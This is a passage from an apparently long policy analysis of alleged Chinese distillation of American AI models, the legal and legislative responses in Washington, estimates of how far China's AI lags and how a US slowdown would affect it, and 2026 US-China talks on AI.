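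Common practice is not much of a legal defence, and in the testimony that Sokhansanj quotes, Musk does not say that xAI used false accounts. But because the practice is common, it is difficult to argue that the training itself is theft only when a Chinese company does it. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) proposes that the United States punish large-scale fraud and leave distillation alone. Fedasiuk argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

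### The charge of double standards

Critics say American AI companies trained their own models largely on other people's work that they took from the internet, mostly without asking or paying (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). When Anthropic accused the three Chinese companies, Musk wrote, "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??"

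Anthropic was easy to criticize because five months earlier it had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. In August 2026 Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued Anthropic, alleging that it had used tens of thousands of songs without permission, some of them from pirate archives (Rai, *Sony Music, Warner Chappell sue Anthropic over copyright infringement*). Anthropic disputes the allegations. OpenAI, Meta and Google face similar lawsuits.

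Just Security replies that the Chinese companies' conduct is different because they used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get past restrictions they knew about. The book authors' lawsuit against Anthropic partly supports that reply. The judge ruled in 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, which needs no permission, but let the authors pursue their claims over pirated copies. So Anthropic's legal trouble came mainly from how it had obtained the books, not from training on them. Someone who applies the same distinction to China can condemn the fraudulent accounts without condemning the training, but would also have to admit that Anthropic obtained some of its material improperly.

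Just Security also points out that authors can sue American companies in American courts. Authors sued Anthropic, and it agreed to pay, but Anthropic is unlikely to collect a similar sum from a company in China. That is a reason to want another remedy, although it doesn't make the Chinese companies' conduct any worse.

Just Security argues for government action mainly on national security grounds, because capabilities taken from American models could reach the Chinese military. If that is right, the government has reason to act regardless of how American companies got their own data. But the same argument would apply to a Chinese company that had obtained the models' answers honestly, so it doesn't show that training on them is theft.

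### The view from China

China's commerce ministry said in September that the American accusations had no "factual or legal" basis and threatened countermeasures if the United States moved to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. Fudan University argues in more detail that Washington is using an ambiguous definition to turn a technical practice into a political issue, partly to protect the returns on American companies' huge investments. It defends distillation at length but does not address the charge about false accounts.

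China's own law may be stricter on that point. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as revised in 2025, forbids a business from using fraud or evading technical protections to obtain data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. A Chinese court might still decide that Claude's answers are not data of this kind, or that Anthropic has no business in China to harm.

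The companies may face more legal risk in China over their customers' data. Anthropic says that relaying customers' requests to Claude was probably inconsistent with privacy laws and the Chinese companies' own terms, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Those customers could complain to Chinese regulators without proving that anyone stole from Anthropic.

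### What Washington has done so far

NSTM-4 contained no penalties. In it, the government promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" against the distillers. Companies had been cautious about coordinating because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Uren found the plan underwhelming and compared it with the ineffective steps Washington had taken during 20 years of Chinese intellectual-property theft. In June President Trump also directed senior officials to work with companies to protect advanced models from theft and copying, Government Executive (2026) reported.

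The main proposal in Congress is the House's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced in April. Despite its title, the bill would not make distillation a crime or create a property right in a model's answers. The State Department would have 180 days to identify foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks" and would publish their names. The president could then choose whether to freeze their American assets. Just Security prefers giving the president this choice because it allows an offer to withhold sanctions if the companies stop.

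The bill defines an attack broadly. A foreign company commits one if it trains a model in breach of terms that specifically forbid it, even if it uses no false name and evades no ban. A start-up in Paris that paid for Claude under its own name and then broke such terms could therefore count as an attacker. An American company that did the same would not, because the bill applies only to foreigners. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports the bill but calls for changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

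The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, and in June Huizenga proposed adding it to a larger bill through an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. It had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass it. Leading lawmakers were then trying to add China measures to the annual defence bill, but these concerned chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). A milder bill from October would have NIST, the federal standards agency, agree with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards against them. That bill went to a House committee, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

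The administration can punish a Chinese company without a new law by putting it on the Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before sending it American technology. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of officials had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies by June, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft".

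In November the Commerce Department did add a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba to the list. According to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, the department cited the risk that the subsidiary would divert AI chips to unauthorised users, not distillation, and Alibaba denied ever having done so. Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* says the department had made no other additions since October 2025. If so, it has not listed any Chinese company for the campaigns that Anthropic began to describe in February. Listing one might not stop the copying anyway. Sokhansanj thinks sanctions may work better as punishment or as a foreign policy tool.

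### Contracts, laws and treaties

Even if a court called distillation theft, the ruling would concern companies. The Chinese companies allegedly broke the terms of private American firms, and they may also have violated the CFAA, an American law. A slowdown agreement would be a promise by the Chinese government, which has never agreed to Anthropic's terms. To connect the copying to the government, investigators would need evidence that officials took part. The House bill would require the State Department to identify any government agencies that had given the distillers material help.

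## How much does China's AI depend on America's, and would it slow down if America did?

China's best models are about seven months behind America's, and they would probably be further behind if Chinese developers could not learn from American ones. The best-known estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, which found that distillation saves Chinese developers about six and a half months. If that is right, Chinese AI would slow down if American AI did, but by less. The seven-month gap is fairly well measured, but the estimate of how much distillation saves rests on thin evidence and changes a lot with its assumptions.

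### How far behind is China?

The most thorough measurement of the gap between Chinese and American models comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. It combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses release dates to work out how many months Chinese models take to match American ones. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

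For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 146.8, so Qwen3-Max was about five months behind. But the margin of error for Qwen3-Max runs from about 140 to 153. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The margin therefore covers almost a year of progress, so an average over many models is much more reliable than any one comparison.

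The size of the lead also depends on whether we measure it in months or in points. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been four months behind the best closed ones. They have also been 8 points behind, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year. The four-month and seven-month figures can differ because progress comes in jumps. When an American company releases a much better model, the gap in points widens at once, while the gap in months grows only as time passes.

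Other estimates are similar. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) said a joint American and British assessment put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind in hacking and other cyber skills. Moonshot claims that K3 is comparable to the best American models.

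Epoch dates a model by its public release, which probably makes the American lead look shorter than it is. ChinaTalk points out that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. If an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equally good one in October, the gap is seven months by release date but nine by completion date. ChinaTalk estimates that unreleased models add about two months to the lead.

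These figures all describe the past. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 distinguishes between how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level and how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The second matters more for a slowdown, but it is a forecast. A seven-month lead means American companies took seven months to get from China's present level to their own. With less compute, Chinese companies might take longer, especially if no new American models came out for them to learn from.

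### The IFP estimate

As ChinaTalk describes it, IFP's calculation starts from the fact that the top American companies have 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP estimates that this advantage alone should give America a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

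We can rebuild the arithmetic by assuming that every doubling of compute is worth the same number of months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each is worth 13 / 4 = 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American compute / Chinese compute)

The 6.5 months that distillation recovers are then worth two doublings of compute, or a fourfold gain. Chinese developers with a sixteenth of the compute therefore do about as well as if they had a quarter. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also likens distillation to having four times as many chips.

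According to ChinaTalk, IFP calibrated its figure for distillation against the little evidence available, such as DeepSeek's R1 experiment, which is a rough guide at best.

The result also looks suspiciously neat, because subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves 6.5, almost exactly the lead that Epoch measures. This match is some evidence that the estimate is right if IFP worked out the effect of distillation from experiments alone, but not if it also used the measured lead to choose the figure. ChinaTalk mentions the experiments as a source for the calibration and doesn't mention the measured lead, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that IFP didn't use it.

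In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho separately estimated how much compute distillation could save and reached a similar answer. DeepSeek's student models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score in graduate-level science, and at least a hundred times less in mathematics. Ho thought the large difference between these figures made both hard to trust. He also considered Olmo 3, the openly published American model, which beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one of the reasons, so he treated a sixfold saving as the upper limit for that case. He tentatively concluded that distillation narrows the compute gap several times over, but probably not tenfold.

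Ho considered it plausible that distillation is worth between two and six times as much compute. On IFP's scaling, China would recover 3.3 months at the low end of that range and 8.4 months at the high end.

The 16-to-1 ratio matters even more. The table applies the same scaling to different estimates of America's advantage, then subtracts the measured lead of seven months. The remainder is the part of the expected lead that China has somehow made up.

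| American compute advantage | Lead expected from compute | Months China has made up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 times | 10.8 | 3.8 |
| 16 times | 13.0 | 6.0 |

The first ratio comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and compares the two countries as a whole. If it were the right one, compute would explain nearly all of the lead, and China would have needed hardly any help from American models to get where it is. The comparison between top companies is probably more relevant, since they train the best models. But even with a ratio of 16 to 1, adding two months to the lead to account for unreleased American models would reduce the last figure in the table from six months to four.

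IFP uses the middle ratio in a report on how the United States should prepare for automated AI research. The report puts the advantage at about tenfold and the lead at about eight months, and says that countering distillation could add about seven more. That would make 15 months, well above the 10.8 months that a tenfold advantage gives on the scaling above. So the two figures of roughly half a year don't fit the same model of how compute turns into a lead, even though they are similar. IFP attributes the seven months to "a US industry estimate", and American AI companies want the government to act against distillation.

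The Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that researchers put China three to six months behind America. It also gives a looser estimate from Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, who thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months in total from following America, because distillation is only one part of the benefit.

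### Reasons to think China depends less

Any months of Chinese progress that distillation doesn't explain could come from better engineering or from compute that outsiders haven't counted. The best reason to take this possibility seriously is DeepSeek, which was one of China's strongest developers. The roughly 150,000 exchanges with Claude that Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek by February 2026 cannot explain much of its progress, although that count leaves out any exchanges with GPT or Grok models.

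DeepSeek has also invented important techniques. Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text. The reinforcement learning method behind R1 does not need a second large model to judge the answers. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* describes Chinese laboratories as the world leaders in research on making models efficient.

These inventions help explain how Chinese companies get so much from their chips, but they may not explain why the gap is so short. If the same technique doubles what both countries get from their chips, a 16-to-1 advantage remains 16 to 1. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can adopt them. An invention narrows the gap only if China has it first and America is slow to copy it, or if it helps small budgets more than large ones.

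Ho doubts that developers with less compute find such improvements faster. Companies spend most of their research compute on experiments, so a company with more chips can test more ideas. OpenAI and Google made many of the largest advances, including the first reasoning models. Ho grants, however, that a shortage of chips pushes researchers to try risky ideas that save compute, and that a company doing enormous training runs may prefer methods it already trusts.

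China's talent is probably the strongest part of the case that it can advance AI without America. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers did their first degrees in China, and more of them are staying there. Toner told the Senate that Chinese researchers are innovative and that it would be a mistake to credit their advances to theft alone. But many of the Chinese-born researchers in such counts work for American companies. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Ho adjusts for the cost of living. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay in the United States.

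Companies that distil still need their own researchers. Ho found that MiniMax and Zhipu were spending more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could simply copy American models.

Distillation may nevertheless have become more valuable since R1 came out in January 2025. American companies now use more than half of their compute for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times. A Chinese company that trains on the answers of a model built this way gets some of the benefit of that compute. An estimate based on R1 could therefore be too low for the models of late 2026.

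### ByteDance stops distilling

In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told the company's AI division not to distil other companies' models. ByteDance is one of China's largest technology companies, and neither Anthropic nor the American security agencies had named it among the companies they accused.

AI Under Heaven gives two reported reasons. The Information, an American technology publication, reported that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. LatePost, a Chinese outlet, reported that Zhang thought distillation could narrow the gap but would make it hard for ByteDance to pull ahead, because it mostly reproduced what Claude could already do. Both reasons could be true. ByteDance had a lot to lose from American sanctions, and a founder who feared them would still rather give staff the ambitious reason.

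Zhang also acknowledged that the ban was causing ByteDance to fall behind, according to the Hindustan Times. This is useful evidence of dependence because Zhang had no obvious reason to exaggerate the value of American models, but it doesn't show how many months ByteDance lost. ByteDance earns enough from its other businesses to offer weaker models for a while, but a start-up such as Moonshot or Zhipu might not survive doing so.

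Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, expressed a similar worry in a July 2024 interview, saying that China would always be a follower if it did not learn to originate rather than imitate. A person familiar with DeepSeek told AI Under Heaven that the company would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not launched. If so, DeepSeek also took from America the idea that large language models were worth building, and no defence against distillation could have prevented that.

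### American chips

Chinese companies depend on American chips as well as the answers of American AI models. 80,000 Hours says about two-thirds of China's AI compute will come from American chips by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but mostly they rent them in data centres abroad, especially in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives full of training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on rented Nvidia chips and fly home with it.

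This kind of dependence would not automatically make China slow down. If America limited its own companies' training but went on selling and renting chips to Chinese ones, China's compute would keep growing. It could even grow faster, because American companies that had to use fewer chips would leave more for other buyers.

Washington has recently begun to close the rental route, and Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that China's lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine months. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

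If China falls further behind in the coming year, that will show it relied on America, but it will be hard to tell what it depended on. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases because it lost access to chips, while DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with hidden reasoning. Artificial Analysis also changed its tests shortly before the November scores, which slightly lowered the Chinese models' results.

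### What would a six-month slowdown do?

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would erase much of America's lead but probably not all of it, and that delaying releases would preserve or even widen the lead.

IFP's figures allow a simple check of both conclusions. China would be 13 months behind on compute alone, but with distillation it is 6.5 months behind. Distillation therefore closes half the gap between what China could build with its own compute and the best American model it can use. The check assumes that distillation always closes half of this gap, and it ignores the two months for which American companies already hold models back.

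Suppose first that limits on development set American models back six months. With only its own compute, China would then be 13 − 6 = 7 months behind America. Distillation halves that gap, so the American lead would fall from 6.5 months to 3.5. America would lose only three months of its lead because Chinese models would also be set back three months.

If each halving of their compute sets American companies back 3.25 months, they would have to give up 72% of it to lose six months. ChinaTalk also argues that losing a large share of compute sets companies back less than people expect, because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. The 72% figure assumes that the companies lose compute once and that their compute then grows as fast as before. If a limit also slowed that growth, the setback would increase every year.

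A limit on automated research would work differently, because it would mainly stop American companies from speeding up. If they continued at today's pace, they would give up only the larger lead that automation might have brought them.

Suppose instead that American companies go on developing models as before but release each one six months later. Their best model is still 13 months ahead of what China could build with its own compute alone, but the best one Chinese developers can use is only seven months ahead. Distillation halves that seven-month gap, which leaves China 3.5 months behind the best model on sale and 9.5 months behind the best model in existence.

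The table shows these results and what would happen if China did not depend on American models at all. The figures show how many months behind China would be.

| Scenario | Behind the best model in existence | Behind the best model on sale |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Limits cost America six months | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| The same, if China doesn't depend on America | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| America releases models six months later | 9.5 | 3.5 |
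| The same, if China doesn't depend on America | 6.5 | 0.5 |

China's dependence on American AI matters a great deal if America limits development. America keeps more than half of its lead if China is dependent, but only about two weeks of it if China isn't. If America only delays releases, dependence matters much less to national security, because China never gets closer to the AI that American companies have internally.

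ChinaTalk gives an example more favourable to America, in which Chinese developers lose the full six months. That could happen if they relied almost entirely on new American models. But if IFP is right that distilling closes only half of the gap, they would probably lose closer to three months.

Delays would still be expensive for the American companies, which would be selling models only a few months ahead of cheaper Chinese ones. ChinaTalk expects them to lose revenue, although it doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies. Delays would also not slow the growth of capabilities inside American companies, which is what many supporters of a slowdown worry about most. A long delay would make stealing the weights more attractive, since a thief would get a model that nobody could yet buy or distil.

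### Why an imitator slows down, and when it stops doing so

A student model can learn from a teacher model only what the teacher does better, so if the teacher stops improving, the student gradually runs out of things to learn. The Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may sometimes go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

China would not slow down immediately, because its developers would still have plenty to learn from the better American models already on sale. On the assumptions above, if America stopped completely, China would continue at half its present speed and catch up after 13 months, the same time it would take using its own compute without any distillation. If America slowed to half speed, China would take 26 months to catch up.

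The same is true of learning from American ideas. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other companies produced their own within months. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Followers know that the problem can be solved, and often roughly how. If American companies discovered less, followers would have fewer solutions to reproduce.

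Once China caught up, the water-skier comparison would no longer apply. Chinese companies would have no better model to copy, but they would still have chips, researchers and extensive experience, and an American slowdown wouldn't limit any of these. Even if they progressed more slowly than American companies do at full speed, they might still outpace American companies under a strict limit.

Automated AI research could end China's dependence on America sooner. Suppose it would double a developer's speed, and America forbids its companies to use it while China does not. America reaches the level of capability needed to automate research and continues at its normal pace. China reaches that level 6.5 months later, then gains a month on America every month and catches up after another 6.5 months. This is the strongest reason for America to worry about a unilateral limit on automated research.

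The doubling may be too generous to China, because automated researchers need compute for their experiments and China has much less of it. According to the Hindustan Times, researchers at Chinese laboratories have also suggested that models able to build their own successors may rely on sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have. A company that copied the results of American research might know too little to organise such research itself. Stolen weights would be more dangerous than distilled answers, since China could use the American model itself to automate its training, as IFP warns.

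China could also respond by changing how it uses its chips. The AI Futures Project points out that both countries divide their chips among many AI companies and other uses. If Beijing made its leading companies pool their compute, the best Chinese project's compute could grow much faster than China's total supply of chips. Beijing would have good reason to try this if an American slowdown seemed to give China a chance to take the lead.

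### How much of its lead can America use?

Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible", so his plan for slowing down also includes limits on chip sales to China and measures against distillation.

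Read literally, the rule lets America give up about seven months of progress, or nine counting unreleased models. It assumes that China keeps the same pace whatever America does. If China depends on America as much as IFP thinks, the rule is too cautious, because America could give up almost 13 months of progress before China caught up.

But Amodei also wants to end the distillation that would make China slow down when America does. If he succeeded, China would fall back to 13 months behind, and American delays would no longer affect it. Under his approach, a six-month American slowdown would leave a lead of seven months, twice the 3.5 months that would remain if distillation continued. In both cases, China would catch up once American delays added up to 13 months.

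People who favour an American slowdown sometimes argue both that China would slow down too and that stopping distillation would give America more room to slow down. Both arguments rely on the same 6.5 months, which America can't count twice. Either China keeps learning from American models and slows down when America does, or it loses access to them and falls further behind at the start.

The calculation also leaves out the risk that Chinese companies, if cut off, might follow ByteDance and invest more in their own research. The Hindustan Times suggests that America could regret the cutoff, because an annoying imitator may be better than a rival that reaches the frontier on its own.

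Tighter chip controls would give America more room without forcing it to choose between a larger lead and a follower that slows down. IFP thinks they could raise the American advantage from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold. On the scaling above, going from tenfold to a hundredfold would add almost 11 months to the lead, though IFP claims only "several". It believes all the measures together might extend the lead to over two years in the best case. Anthropic expects that closing off chips and distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, and another CFR analysis predicts a lead "measured in years, not months". All three support the controls whose benefits they estimate, and China's domestic chip industry could reduce those benefits over time.

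David Sacks draws the opposite conclusion from a similar estimate of the lead. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that America is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, he argued against slowing American AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV. The best argument for his view is that if the first country to automate AI research pulls ahead quickly, a lead of a few months at that point could matter far more than it does today.

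If every month of America's lead matters, though, chip sales matter as well as regulation. 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad while he was at the White House. IFP estimated that with no exports or smuggling, America would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China, and that unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 chip would cut this to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. On the scaling above, even a fall from 21 to 6.7 times would shorten America's lead by about five months, if the same ratios applied to all the chips in use. That is more than the three months America would lose in the example of limits on development.

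Ordinary safety rules would reduce America's lead much less than either. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the effect of safety advocates' concrete demands at perhaps 1 or 2%. If that means losing 2% of American compute, the lead would shrink by about three days. People who oppose such rules because of China need a reason to think the rules would shrink it by far more than that.

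Qian doubts that any lead would change the politics. When people in Washington told her that America should get further ahead before it slowed down, she asked how far, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks many Americans worry less about the measured gap than about Chinese advantages that have little to do with frontier models, and mistake China's ambitions and resources for achievements. If she is right, a 13-month lead would prompt the same calls for a longer one as a seven-month lead.

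ChinaTalk's argument that America could slow down without an agreement therefore holds for a limited slowdown. A delay of three or even six months would probably leave America ahead. If the companies delayed only releases, they would keep at least their present lead in the models they had built. The argument is much weaker for a slowdown lasting years, because America would eventually use up the 13 months even if every assumption here were right.

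America also can't keep dangerous capabilities from China for long by slowing down on its own. IFP expected that by the end of 2026 Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the first model to raise serious national security concerns. If American companies delayed their next such model by six months, the Chinese equivalent might arrive three months later than otherwise, giving defenders a little more time to fix vulnerable software. To delay Chinese models by years, America would need China to hold back its own companies.

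## What have Washington and Beijing said and agreed about AI and copying?

By early December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They had published no agreement on copying or on a slowdown. President Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent say Xi Jinping also agreed, at a meeting in November, to "joint guardrails" and to human control of military decisions, but China's official account of the meeting contains neither promise.

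| Meeting in 2026 | Both governments confirm | Only one side reports |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | An official dialogue on AI | A "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors (US) |
| Chengdu, July | Nothing in public | Chinese officials defended distillation but were open to acting on theft (US) |
| Washington, 23–25 September | The dialogue, another exchange in November, a channel for AI incidents | An agreement to say "super intelligence" instead of AI (US) |
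| Shenzhen, 19 November | That the leaders discussed cooperating on AI | "Joint guardrails" and human control of military decisions (US) |

### Beijing and Chengdu

The two countries had held no official AI talks since 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Bessent had already said much the same on television. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit, which covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths, doesn't mention AI.

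Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists the White House memo on "industrial-scale" copying among the moves China hawks in the administration made before the summit to undercut the case for better relations. Trump and Xi still agreed to the talks.

American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. Three people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Commerce Department officials had warned the regulators that some collection of American models' answers could amount to intellectual-property theft. Only one American official has described the Chinese reply, according to The Straits Times. The official said the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said Beijing was open to acting on real theft, but made no concrete commitment. China's internet regulator did not comment. Beijing has since defended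 distillation in public, so that part of the official's account is easy to believe. Its commerce ministry did not repeat the offer to act on theft when it answered the American accusations in September.

The offer may not be worth much to Washington in any case, because a government that considers distillation legitimate could keep such a promise by prosecuting hackers and dishonest employees, without acting against the companies that Anthropic accuses. The two governments would first have to agree on which conduct counts as theft, and American law doesn't clearly settle that either.

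The day after Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation in July, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026). He was answering a question about the coming summit, not Bessent's threat, but the threat evidently hadn't changed China's official position.

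### Washington in September

Asia Times (2026) reported in July that AI risks and intellectual property would top the agenda when Xi visited Washington. The AI item the two governments published afterwards covers only the risks and benefits of AI.

In China's version of the agreement, reported in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides would set up an AI dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's version, quoted in EdexLive's *US President Donald Trump and China President Xi Jinping set up crisis* (2026), is almost identical but calls the technology "super intelligence".

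That exception helps in judging later American claims. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the phrase used by the US side", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, and China's list of outcomes still uses "AI". Beijing seems only to have decided not to object to the term.

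The text was unlikely to include a slowdown. Trump had rejected Amodei's proposal earlier that month, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the White House talks, Xi offered to continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The two countries could work together to prevent misuse and still develop AI as fast as possible.

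### Shenzhen, and Miami to come

Shortly before the November meeting, Bessent said in a speech that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On the day of the meeting, before he met Xi, Trump told other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

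The fullest Chinese account of the meeting is *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, and that Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan, but the plan is for the relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

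Trump described a more specific result the next day, telling reporters, "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails." He gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KDLG's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). The guardrails may be something new, or Trump may have meant the dialogue and incident channel that the two sides had agreed on in September.

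Bessent's claim about military AI is more precise, but he worded it in two ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. An automatic air-defence system that fires on incoming missiles would break the broader promise but might not break the narrower one. Xi may well have accepted one of them, since both are consistent with his general remark about human control and with what China agreed on nuclear weapons in 2024, but without a published text nobody outside the meeting can tell which.

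Daily Sabah had also reported that the two sides would work out the details of the incident channel that day. The account by 杨 and 王 mentions neither the channel nor the exchange due in November.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The unfinished business AsiaOne lists for that meeting is about tariffs. The meeting would also be an obvious occasion to put the guardrails in writing, if both leaders want to.

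### Beijing's case on distillation

On 9 September, the day after the American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that model developers use everywhere, including in the United States. In January eight Chinese government agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial uses.

The ministry also accused Washington of double standards, because American companies have disclosed that they distilled Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). This is a good reply to anyone who thinks distillation is wrong in itself, but a weaker one to the actual complaint, because a company that releases an open-weight model for others to build on has usually given permission, and Anthropic has refused it.

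The ministry also complained that some American AI companies abuse their dominant position by putting "overly broad geographic restrictions" and other unfair terms in their user agreements, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. This complaint is more relevant to the charge of false accounts, because if it is unfair to bar Chinese customers, a customer who hides being Chinese looks less guilty. But the ministry did not make that argument outright, and it neither admitted nor defended the use of false accounts.

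China's commerce ministry said Washington's motive is to preserve a monopoly over computing power and data. It also accused the United States of using security agencies to serve private commercial interests, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). American officials and AI companies openly say they want to stay ahead of China. That gives them a reason to publicise the copying, but it doesn't make the accusations false.

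### Why Beijing is cool to a slowdown

No published account of these meetings shows either government proposing a slowdown to the other, so the main evidence of Beijing's view is its reaction to Amodei. A foreign ministry spokesman said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI. He was plainly hostile to the way Amodei framed his plan, but he did not refuse to discuss limits. David Sacks has said that China has already rejected a slowdown, which goes further than what the spokesman said.

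*China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) says that China's leaders worry more about political and social harm than about human extinction. They don't want chatbots to give forbidden answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, make users psychologically dependent, or help start a movement that could threaten the Communist Party. Most new AI models for the public must pass government tests before release. Officials can therefore already hold back a model, which would help with a slowdown that only delays releases, although they now test mainly for dangers other than extinction.

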